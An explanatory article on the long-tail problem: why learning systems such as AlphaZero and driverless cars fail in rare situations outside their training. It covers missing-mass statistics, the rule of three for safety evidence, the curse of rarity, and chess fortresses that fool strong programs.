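# The long-tail problem for learning systems: rare situations outside what was trained, from chess and Go to the road

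## What the long-tail problem is and how a game-playing program learns

The long-tail problem is the difficulty learning systems have with situations that are each very unlikely but that, taken together, come up regularly. A learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples or practice, unlike older kinds of program, which follow instructions that somebody wrote case by case. Such a program can play a board game better than any human and still do something senseless in a situation that its practice never contained. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Melanie Mitchell, who works on artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, defines the long tail as "the vast range of possible unexpected situations an AI system could be faced with".

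In July 2022, at the Moscow Chess Open, a chess-playing robot broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger in an unexpected situation of this sort. The Washington Times (2022) described a video in which the robot's arm lifts a piece off the board, the boy quickly sets another piece down on the same square, and the arm comes back for that piece and closes on his finger. Adults took about 15 seconds to free him. He returned the next day with the finger in a cast and finished the tournament, according to The Moscow Times (2022).

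Nobody reported anything wrong with the robot's chess. The rules of chess cover whose turn it is and where each piece may go, but not hands, and a board with a finger on it corresponds to no chess position. Sergei Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the boy had hurried and had not given the robot time to respond, though IT World Canada also quoted him as saying that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws". Lazarev told reporters that the federation had rented the machine and that it had a long record of events without incident, according to Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022). His deputy called the incident the first accident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people.

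This does not show that the accident was a failure of learning. Nobody has shown that the arm had learned its movements, and a fixed routine (go to the square, close the gripper) with no check for a hand would have done the same damage. The accident is still a useful illustration because the arm had run for 15 quiet years before it encountered a child in a hurry, an ordinary event that its designers' description of the task did not cover.

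### The long tail on the road

Mitchell's main example is driving. She ranks the situations a car might meet from most to least likely, starting with red traffic lights, which every car meets all the time, and ending with a snowman in the middle of a fast road. Plotted as a curve, the likelihoods drop steeply and then stay just above zero for a long way, forming the "long tail". She says the likelihoods are her own guesses, so the curve is only an illustration. Her argument holds even if the guesses are well off, as long as there are so many unlikely situations that some car somewhere regularly encounters one.

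Engineers call a single situation of this sort an edge case. Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks their safety "is won or lost" in edge cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, should count as an edge case for a driverless taxi. The raincoat, boots and lights are all ordinary, but a car's makers may have trained it on thousands of examples of each and none of the combination.

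The companies have long known this. By September 2015, the cars in the Google project that later became Waymo had driven as far as a typical American adult would in more than 90 years. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) still acknowledged that a million miles of testing could not be expected to show the project's staff everything. They set up a team to "dream up rare and diabolical situations" and stage them on a test track. This is sensible, and it helps with the situations the team thinks of.

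A decade later, an autonomous-vehicle executive named Olson sharply criticized the general approach in Tech Brew (2026). He compared it to Pokémon, since the aim is to collect every edge case so that the car will already have seen whatever happens next. He thought this worked badly because the tail is so long that cars keep meeting new situations. He contrasted the cars with a 16-year-old fresh out of driving school, who has seen very little but copes by reasoning about unfamiliar situations. Olson has a commercial interest in how people think about this, but Mitchell, who does not sell cars, had reached much the same diagnosis in 2019.

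Mitchell calls what the teenager has common sense. In an Aeon essay quoted in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019), she imagines a driver who rounds a bend and finds something lying in the road. The driver would keep going over a torn paper bag or a tumbleweed, swerve around broken glass, stop for a dog, and expect a flock of pigeons to get out of the way. The driver might also go straight through a pile of snow but steer around a snowman. Both are made of snow, so a system that has only learned to recognise snow can't make that distinction; the driver has to know something about why people build snowmen. In the slides for a January 2022 talk, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell listed what she considers the components of human understanding: intuitive physics, biology and psychology, mental models of cause and effect, extensive knowledge of the world,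 and a capacity for abstraction and analogy.

This claim is about people as much as machines. The essay supports it with examples that readers will recognise from their own driving, but gives no figures for how often drivers get such cases right, and people do crash. The narrower claim, that people have some way of dealing with situations they have never met, is hard to dispute.

More data may not solve this problem. An article in Nautilus in March 2017 illustrated why with a made-up stream of numbers that somebody samples to estimate its average. The average stays around 100 until, after 1,000 samples, a value of 1 million raises it to about 1,000. Values of that size then recur about every thousand samples, and after a million samples the estimate looks settled, but then a value of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000. The person sampling had good reason to stop each time, but the estimate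 kept failing because the rare values were also enormous. Driving resembles this stream to the extent that deaths occur in situations a car meets only once in a million miles.

### What games leave out

Later in her book, Mitchell points out that games are much easier for a learner. The rules are clear, the reward is simple (win or lose), there are few possible actions, and in a game like chess the player has full information about the game. A task with these properties is a well-defined domain. Everything that could matter to a chess player's next move fits in a short list defined by the rules.

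She contrasts this with a remark by Douglas Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University, in an October 2017 Q&A with Quartz. Hofstadter observed that a situation in the world has no boundaries. A driver has no list of the relevant facts. A football bouncing out between two parked cars is relevant because a child may be running after it, and the driver has to think of the child without seeing one.

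Mitchell has kept to this view even as the technology has changed a great deal. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she grants that recent systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians with long-standing problems. The essay is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She says they "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't", and that they have particular trouble with tasks that differ enough from their training data. She writes that these puzzling failures have persisted as the systems have progressed, and she thinks tests built from fixed tasks miss the open-ended nature of real work.

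### How AlphaZero learns to play

The way a program practices helps explain why it is so strong in some situations and weak in others. The standard example is AlphaZero, from the London laboratory DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that AlphaZero was given only the rules, started with random moves, and within 24 hours played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level.

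The program is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a position as input and gives two outputs. The first, **p**, gives each possible move a probability, as a proposal for what to play. The second, *v*, is a single number that estimates how the game will end for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The parameters start out random, so the first proposals and estimates are worthless.

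Before choosing a move, the program uses the network to guide a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. During training, each search consisted of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and moves forward, at each step favouring moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions so far. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the averages for the moves that led there. People usually measure search in visits, the number of positions the program examines per move.

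Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a capture a probability of 60 per cent and a quiet move 10 per cent. The first simulations mostly follow the capture. A few moves later, the capture turns out to lose the queen, so its average value falls and the remaining simulations shift towards the quiet move. After all 800 simulations, the capture might have 5 per cent of the visits and the quiet move 70 per cent. These shares, written **π**, are normally a better guide to the best move than the search's starting probabilities, **p**, because they take account of consequences that **p** did not reflect.

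The data come from self-play: the program plays against itself. The latest version of the network guides the search for both sides, and each side picks its moves in proportion to **π**. At the end of the game the rules determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game now has two better answers attached to it than the network originally gave, the search's verdict on the moves and the actual outcome. Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to reduce the quantity

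l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves *a*. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when it gave a low probability to moves that the search ended up preferring. The last term discourages extreme parameter values, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next games. The search does better with a better network, and its verdicts in turn give the network something better to imitate.

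AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. DeepMind then matched it against Stockfish, a leading chess engine that evaluated positions using features human experts had worked out by hand. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It could play well while examining so few because its network steered the search away from unpromising moves.

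The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish at chess had no training in Go.

### Which positions the network knows best

A system's training distribution is the set of situations it encounters in training and how often it encounters each one. Engineers who train a network on photographs choose the distribution when they choose the photographs, but nobody directly chooses AlphaZero's. Its training positions come from its own games, and which positions come up depends on how the network already rates the moves.

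When the network rates a move as bad, the search gives it few visits, so the program rarely plays it and the network gets little practice at judging the positions that follow. Little is lost if the move really is bad and opponents also play sensibly. But the network also gets little practice with positions that follow a move it has wrongly rated as bad, and with whole regions of the game that two competent players would never enter together. The program therefore learns most about positions that arise when programs like it play well.

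The designers built in some protection by mixing random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search during training, so that the search occasionally examined unpromising moves. The program also chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, so it sometimes played weaker ones. This works well for positions one or two odd moves away from normal play, but does very little for positions that require a long run of odd moves. If each odd move had a chance of 1 in 100, a specific sequence of ten would have a chance of 1 in 10²⁰, and 44 million games would almost certainly not contain it. The random games at the beginning of training do reach strange positions, but the network is still too weak then to learn much from them.

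Almost every chess position after the opening is new to the program. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷, while 44 million training games, even at 200 positions each, contain fewer than 10¹⁰. The network is therefore nearly always extrapolating from positions that resemble the current one in some respect, and the match against Stockfish suggests that it does so very well. It is more likely to go wrong when training included few or no positions of the same kind. Researchers call such a situation out-of-distribution, though there is no sharp boundary.

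Silver and colleagues checked how broad AlphaZero's skill was by looking at the 12 openings that human players use most, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database. They found that the program had discovered all of them by itself and played them frequently in training. It also beat Stockfish in matches that started from each one, which they took as a sign that it had mastered "a wide spectrum of chess play". That is a reasonable reading, but these openings are popular because strong players consider them good, so the test stayed within the part of chess where the program gets the most practice from self-play.

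The search is a further safeguard because it uses the exact rules and can work out what follows from a move even when the network's first estimate is poor. Silver and colleagues also point out that the search averages many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel. But in a region where the network errs in the same direction on nearly every position, the average will be wrong too, and the program may have to search far ahead to reach a position where the mistake is obvious.

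### Inside and outside the rules

A chess position in which White has seven queens is very rare but *inside the rules*, meaning that the domain's own description allows for it, and AlphaZero's input can represent it. The input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Most of them mark where each side's pieces of a given type stand, now and over the preceding moves, and the rest record things like castling rights and repetitions. Seven queens appear as seven marks on a grid that usually holds one. The search uses the same rules as in any other position, and the right move is among the 4,672 that the output can express. If the program plays badly here, the network's estimates are at fault, and a longer search may well make up for them.

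A finger on the board is *outside the rules*. None of the 119 grids can represent it, and "stop and wait" is not one of the 4,672 moves. More search doesn't help, because the search can simulate only legal chess moves, and no sequence of them includes an injury. Even a perfect chess engine would not change the outcome. Any safeguard would have to come from another part of the machine, built by people who had anticipated a finger on the board.

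A changed rule also falls outside what the program was trained on, though less completely. Suppose pawns could move backwards. Engineers could add the new rule to the search, which would then look ahead correctly, but the network guiding it would still reflect its training on 44 million games in which no pawn moved backwards. Mitchell gives a similar example from Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. If an experimenter moves the paddle a little way up the screen, the program's input can still represent the new picture, but no such picture appeared in training.

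The domains in which researchers have looked for such failures can therefore be ranked by how much their descriptions leave out, from least to most. Chess leaves out the least, because every position a program meets is legal, however odd. In altered video games, the experimenters change something that the original game kept fixed, and in games with unknown rules, the player has to work out the description itself. Public roads have a highway code, but it covers only what road users ought to do, not everything a car might meet, such as a snowman.

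## How rare situations add up

Suppose a driverless taxi can meet 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and each kind has a probability of 1 in 10 million on any given trip. Someone who took one trip a day for 80 years would almost certainly never meet any particular kind. But the 10,000 probabilities add up to about 1 in 1,000 per trip, so the same passenger would meet about 30 rare situations in total.

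Now suppose a company trains the taxi on a million trips. These contain about 1,000 encounters with rare situations, which sounds like a decent sample. The chance that a million trips all miss one particular kind is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

so about 9,050 of the 10,000 kinds have never come up. About 905 have come up once, 45 twice, and one or two of them three times.

The company then runs a fleet that makes a million trips a day. Every day the fleet meets about 1,000 rare situations, and about 900 of them are of a kind absent from training. Even if the taxis handle nine out of ten of these sensibly, they make 90 mistakes a day. A passenger would have to take about 11,000 trips, on average, to experience one.

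### Unseen mass

The unseen mass, which statisticians usually call the missing mass, is the probability that the next situation is of a kind absent from the data so far. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. In the example, that is 9,050 × 1/10,000,000, or about 905 in a million. This calculation requires a full list of kinds and their probabilities, which the example provides but a real company does not have.

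Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, give the codebreaker's version: after observing certain cipher keys, what is the probability that the next one will be different? The Good-Turing estimate needs only two counts:

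unseen mass ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

This works because an observation that is the only one of its kind in the log would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. The share of such observations therefore measures how often surprises have been occurring. In the example, 905 kinds appeared once in a million trips, and 905 / 1,000,000 matches the figure from the full list. Ordinary situations such as red traffic lights have thousands of entries each, so they add nothing to the count.

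The estimate does not work for every distribution. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that it fails, in relative terms, when each kind is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before it, because the probabilities drop too fast. It works when they drop slowly and leave a heavy tail. For such tails, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that hardly any other method could converge faster. Good-Turing therefore works best on heavy tails, which are the kind people worry about on roads.

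In practice, someone also has to decide what counts as a kind of situation. Koopman's child in a yellow raincoat among reflected red lights is familiar if the log groups all pedestrians together, but new if it separates them by each combination of clothing and lighting. Finer categories produce more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate of the unseen mass. A company could make its unseen mass look small by using coarse categories, without changing what its cars can handle.

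### Why more data helps so slowly

The example understates the company's problem in one respect, because it makes all the rare kinds of situation equally rare, so the fleet encounters most of them fairly soon. After 47 million trips, or seven weeks of driving, the fleet would meet only about 9 unseen situations a day. On Mitchell's curve, however, for every rare situation there are others that are rarer still.

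A power law is a simple way to describe a tail like this. Rank the kinds from commonest to rarest and let the probability of the *k*-th be

p(k) = C k^(−a)

where *C* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *a* must be greater than 1 for that to be possible. With *a* = 2, the tenth kind is 100 times rarer than the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail.

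After *n* trips, kind *k* has come up about n × C k^(−a) times. If this number is well above 1, the kind has almost certainly appeared, and if it is well below 1, it probably has not. The border between the two lies where the number equals 1, which is at rank

K = (Cn)^(1/a)

The unseen mass is roughly the total probability of all the kinds beyond K. Adding up C k^(−a) from K onwards (by integrating) gives

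C K^(1−a) / (a − 1)

Since K grows as n^(1/a), the unseen mass shrinks as n^((1−a)/a), or n^(−(1−1/a)). The sharp border is a simplification that affects only the constant factor. Ben-Hamou and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to Karlin, that the number of kinds seen exactly once grows as n^(1/a). Dividing that number by *n* gives Good and Turing's estimate of the unseen mass, which has the same exponent.

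With *a* = 2, the unseen mass falls as one over the square root of the number of trips, so halving it takes four times as many trips. With *a* = 1.5, it falls as one over the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. The table applies this to the invented fleet, starting each row after the first million trips, when the fleet meets about 905 unseen situations a day. The figures are optimistic because they assume that a taxi handles a kind of situation perfectly after meeting it once.

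| Tail | Trips until about 90 unseen a day | Trips until about 9 unseen a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equally rare kinds | 24 million (24 days) | 47 million (47 days) |
| Power law, *a* = 2 | 100 million (100 days) | 10 billion (27 years) |
| Power law, *a* = 1.5 | 1 billion (nearly 3 years) | 1 trillion (about 2,700 years) |

All three fleets have the same record on the first day, so a company could not tell from its count of unseen situations alone which outcome to expect. It could also check what share of the known kinds have appeared only once. The theorem also implies that, under a power law, this share approaches 1/*a*. If it is two-thirds in a large log, *a* is about 1.5 and the company should expect the outcome in the last row.

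Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same law in a machine-learning model. Each example has a single feature that determines the right answer, and the learner gets the answer wrong if it has never seen that feature, so its error rate equals the unseen mass. Hutter simulated such learners and found exponents close to the predicted values of 1/2 for *a* = 2 and 1/11 for *a* = 1.1. With an exponent of 1/11, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

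This learner only memorises, however. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with one in which hidden rules build each example out of parts, and those parts out of smaller parts. With enough data, a learner can detect the rules from correlations between the parts, and then it doesn't need to have met every combination. Its error follows an S-shaped curve, staying high for a long time and then dropping steeply, and experiments with deep image-recognition networks support this. The child in the raincoat consists of familiar parts, so a system that learned in this way might cope. How much of the road's tail consists of such recombinations is an open question. The power law describes the rest of the tail, the situations a system has to meet in order to learn them.

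### What a record without failures is worth

Not every unseen situation ends badly, and a passenger or regulator mostly cares about the ones that do. The usual evidence is a long run without a failure. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A high *p* would make such a run unlikely, so one can ask how high *p* could be before the chance of the run fell to 5 per cent:

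(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

Drug regulators rely on the rule of three. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has a given side effect, the drug might still cause it in up to 1 patient in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to label a side effect's frequency can make it look more common than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit, 3/n, and the true rate could be anywhere below it.

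In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Commercial fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars, so they could cover the same distance in less time.

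At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a fatality rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. No record of that length could have shown much more, so it would be unfair to count this against the cars.

The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum. One death along the way raises it to about 435 million, by Kalra and Paddock's formula for runs with failures. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, since the relative error with *x* deaths is roughly 1.96/√x. At the human rate, that many deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, and safer cars would have to drive further. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, it would take 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion to have an 80 per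 cent chance. For a 5 per cent improvement the distance is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, the carmaker Volvo and Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, all used the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in their models, although it is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It is also a weak objection to the figure of 5 billion miles, because a fleet would expect about 43 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only above 30.

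They themselves point out another weakness, that the human benchmark is a "moving target". It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to about 1.2 in 2024, which would lower the minimum to 250 million miles. More common events are much easier to test. A developer can show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, and the rate of reported crashes with 1.6 million crash-free miles. Developers can therefore find out fairly quickly whether their cars crash more often than people do, but these tests provide almost no direct evidence about the rare situations in which people die.

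### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all assume that each trial is independent of the others, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that chance decides which situation comes next. Ben-Hamou and colleagues concede that independence may be unrealistic even in the classic applications, because a word in a sentence depends on the words before it. Trips depend on one another too. A hundred trips down the same street on the same dry afternoon are closer to one test than to a hundred. If a million trips are all made up of groups like this, they count as about 10,000 independent trials, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million.

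Rare situations can also become more common. Suppose one of the rare kinds in the invented example is a rider on a new type of electric scooter, and a shop starts selling the scooters cheaply. The probability of meeting one on a trip rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The fleet now meets 100 of them a day, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the training trips contained none. The Good-Turing estimate stays at 905 in a million until someone recalculates it from newer trips. The failures will also happen at about the same time, because every taxi runs the same software and meets the scooters in the same week.

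Moving the fleet to a new city can sharply increase the number of unseen situations. After 46 million trips in its home city, the invented fleet has met all but about 100 of the 10,000 kinds and runs into about 10 unseen situations a day. If half the rare kinds in the new city are local to it (an unfamiliar tram, a festival, a local habit at junctions), the number rises to about 505 a day. The old estimate was correct only for the old city. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a short reply on a mailing list about system safety, attached this condition to the RAND figures. A colleague had worked out that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas added that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers, which test fleets that stay in sunny suburbs don't do.

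The arithmetic fails most completely when an opponent picks the situation. Suppose a game-playing program has lost none of its last million games. The rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in a million, provided that future opponents play like past ones. But an opponent who finds a single position the program misjudges, and can steer the game there, will win every time. It doesn't matter how rare the position is in ordinary play, because the opponent is choosing it deliberately.

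### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that a system may learn very little even from the rare situations it does meet. They complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" without defining it, and they consider the shape of the tail "not essential". They see the problem as rarity itself, because dangerous events are so scarce that most of the data contain hardly any information about them. This is compatible with the power-law calculation, in which the shape mattered a lot, because that calculation was about how soon new kinds of situation turn up, while Liu and Feng are concerned with how much a network learns from the data it has.

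Training changes a neural network's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out which change would improve the result for each one, and applies the average. This average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move. In the invented example, a batch of 1,000 trips contains one rare situation on average, and a particular kind of rare situation appears in about one batch in 10,000. In all the other batches, the changes come from trips unrelated to that kind of situation.

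Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the gradient. One averages over all the examples, and the other counts only the safety-critical ones and sets the rest to zero. If the ordinary examples cancel out on average, both methods are right on average, but the first is noisier. Liu and Feng also assume that the changes are about as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. If ρ is the share of critical examples, then

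variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only critical ones

When only one example in a million is critical, the noise (measured as variance) is at least a million times greater, and averaging it away takes at least a million times as many examples. They describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ (6 for one in a million), so the growth is proportional to 1/ρ.

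The two assumptions fit different stages of training. Ordinary trips teach a driving network little once it can drive, but nearly everything at the start. The changes for ordinary and critical examples are most alike at the start, when the parameters are still random. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly, and the general point does not depend on the exact factor. As a car gets safer, its dangerous moments become rarer, so it has fewer and fewer examples from which to learn to be even safer.

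Training only on the critical examples requires finding them first. In their preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng explain that crashes are not enough, because the network also needs near misses, in which the car did the right thing. They add that even a recording of a crash may include driving from before the danger arose, which teaches the network nothing about safety. Software that picks out critical moments faces the same imbalance. Suppose it catches every one of them and raises a false alarm in only 1 of every 1,000 ordinary moments. If one moment in a million is critical, it still produces about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. The standard remedies for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, and the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to 1.

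In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) try to get around the rarity of critical events in stages. Each stage makes the data set denser in these events, so the model never has to find one case among a million in a single step. They want a model that misses few dangerous moments and raises few false alarms, because they find that existing methods tend to manage only one or the other.

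Concentrating the data this way makes better use of the roughly 950 kinds of rare situation that the invented fleet has met in training. It does not help with the other 9,050 unless somebody thinks of them and simulates them. For those, Liu and Feng look to systems that generalise and reason better, noting that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. They consider models trained on large amounts of text and images promising because the training data includes knowledge from outside driving, but they add that these models also generate false information.

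## Chess: strong programs in positions their own games never reach

Tromp (2025) estimates in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴* that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. He built a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that contains every legal one, and drew 2 million at random. With help from other programmers, he either found a game that leads to each sampled position or proved that none exists. Just over 5 per cent were legal, which gives his estimate a margin of error below 1 per cent. The estimate is about 1/200 of the textbook figure of 10⁴⁷.

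AlphaZero trained on almost none of the legal chess positions. Silver and colleagues report that it played 44 million training games and made 700,000 updates with 4,096 positions each. That gives about 2.9 billion training positions, or about 65 per game. Even if no position was repeated, AlphaZero trained on only 1 in 1.7 × 10³⁵ legal positions.

Most legal positions look weird, as a contributor to *On the number of chess positions*, a chess.com discussion, acknowledges. Gourion, a mathematician at Avignon University, proved that excluding pawn promotions leaves fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal arrangements. If the true number is close to that limit, training still covered only about 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them.

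Ratios like these can't explain why a program fails, because they apply equally to positions it plays well, including nearly all of those in AlphaZero's unbeaten match against Stockfish. To find a program's weaknesses, people have had to look for positions that are new in some particular way.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a set-up that lets the weaker side hold a draw because the stronger side cannot break through. The best-known example in computer chess comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, normally far more than enough to win. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind interlocking pawns on one side of the board, and all three bishops are on dark squares. They can never attack a light square, so White's king can move from one light square to another for as long as the game lasts.

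A person can see this without calculating any moves. White has seven legal moves. Four move the king to a light square and draw. The other three are pawn moves, and all lose. Two of those capture a rook, which looks tempting but opens the wall.

In *Diversifying AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave this position to a version of AlphaZero. Its network assigned about the same probability to every legal move, good or bad. The position is a draw, but the network's value estimate was a win, and the estimate after the search was a loss.

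Search is most useful when looking ahead leads to something decisive, such as a lost queen. In a fortress, it leads to more positions like the current one. The rules declare a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, or when a position keeps recurring, and Black has many ways to shuffle pieces without repeating. Suppose White has 4 moves to consider at each turn and Black has 10. Covering every line for four moves by each side means examining about 2.6 million positions (40⁴), and the program had 1 million simulations. Until the search reaches a draw under the rules, it has to rely on the network's estimates, which are the source of the error. Search did help in another Penrose position, where both of White's legal moves draw. The network predicted a win for White, and the search corrected this to a draw.

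A search can also fail by concentrating on the wrong moves. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, failed to find after examining 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5 per cent followed from a single capture, which the network had given a 15.8 per cent probability of being the best move. Nearly all the rest followed from a check it had rated at 7.4 per cent. Unlike with a fortress, more search could in principle have solved the puzzle, but the network's initial ratings still steered the search after tens of millions of positions.

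### What practice changes

Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the program struggled with Penrose's positions because it had never practised them, a simpler explanation than his long-standing argument that human understanding is more than computation. They collected 53 fortresses and similar puzzles, of which AlphaZero solved 3.64 per cent. They then had it start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 96.23 per cent.

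That could mean it had only learned those 53 positions. To check, the researchers split the set at random, let the program practise on one part and tested it on the other, where it solved 88 per cent. So it had learned something about fortresses, or at least about fortresses like these. When they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on a different one, the success rate was only 12 per cent, so how much the practice helped depended on how similar the new positions were.

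The program's failures on a second set, of puzzles that require several correct moves in a row, were harder to fix. Practice raised the share solved from 12 to 76 per cent. Starting some games partway through the solutions raised it to 88 per cent, and making the program choose more varied moves raised it to 94 per cent. The last gain on the fortresses came from changing the counter of moves without progress, presumably because this sometimes put the draw only a few moves away. The program eventually solved every puzzle but one, and Zahavy and colleagues concluded that nothing about these positions is beyond computation.

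These experiments used a weaker AlphaZero that took less than a day to train, and people had chosen the puzzles because they fool computers, so the 3.64 per cent does not measure how often a program misjudges positions in ordinary games. The weakness matters more against an opponent who aims for such positions. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the engine overreached. Rybka's evaluation was hand-written, so this kind of weakness is not limited to learned programs. More learning is not always the remedy either. Joseph Ellis's Crystal, a variant of Stockfish, includes code written specifically to detect fortresses.

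### A team of AlphaZeros

Starting practice from puzzle positions requires a collection of puzzles. Zahavy and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need one. They trained a team of players with different styles, so that one might correctly evaluate a position that another misjudged.

The team has ten players that share one network, with an extra input marking which player is to move. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also receive a reward for reaching different positions from their teammates. For each player *i*, the training program records how often each type of piece stands on each square, together with castling rights, and averages this over many positions to get a list of numbers ψᵢ. It then finds the teammate *j* with the most similar list. If φ describes the current position in the same terms, the extra reward is

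(1 − (d/ℓ₀)³) × φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ), where d = ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖

The second factor is high when the pieces stand where player *i* puts them more often than player *j*. The first factor is positive while the distance *d* between the two players is below a chosen value ℓ₀, so the reward pushes them apart. At ℓ₀ the extra reward is zero and only winning counts. Beyond ℓ₀ the factor is negative, so the reward pulls them back together. Without this limit, a player could keep increasing its reward by making strange and bad moves.

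The resulting players castled at different times, preferred different pawn structures, and chose different moves in well-known openings. Grandmasters also play all of those opening moves. Together, the players used the same number of training games as a single AlphaZero, so the variety did not come from extra training.

To solve a puzzle, every player runs its own search and proposes a move, and a rule then chooses among the players without knowing the answer. One rule picks the player whose proposed move received the most visits in its search. Another picks the player with the highest value estimate, and a more cautious version first subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. Zahavy and colleagues mostly used a rule that takes the players whose estimates are within a small margin of the highest and picks the one with the lowest estimate. This guards against choosing a player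 just because its estimate is the most overoptimistic.

On a set of 200 puzzles gathered by computer-chess enthusiasts, the fully trained team solved about 9 per cent more than player 0 alone. On the other four sets, the team solved under 2 per cent more, the same number, or slightly fewer, with the loss within the margin of error. Always choosing the right player would have given much better results, so the team often contained the solution but the rule failed to pick it. The ten searches also took ten times as much computation as one. To allow for this, Zahavy and colleagues compared a varied team with repeated attempts by its best member, and the varied team still solved more.

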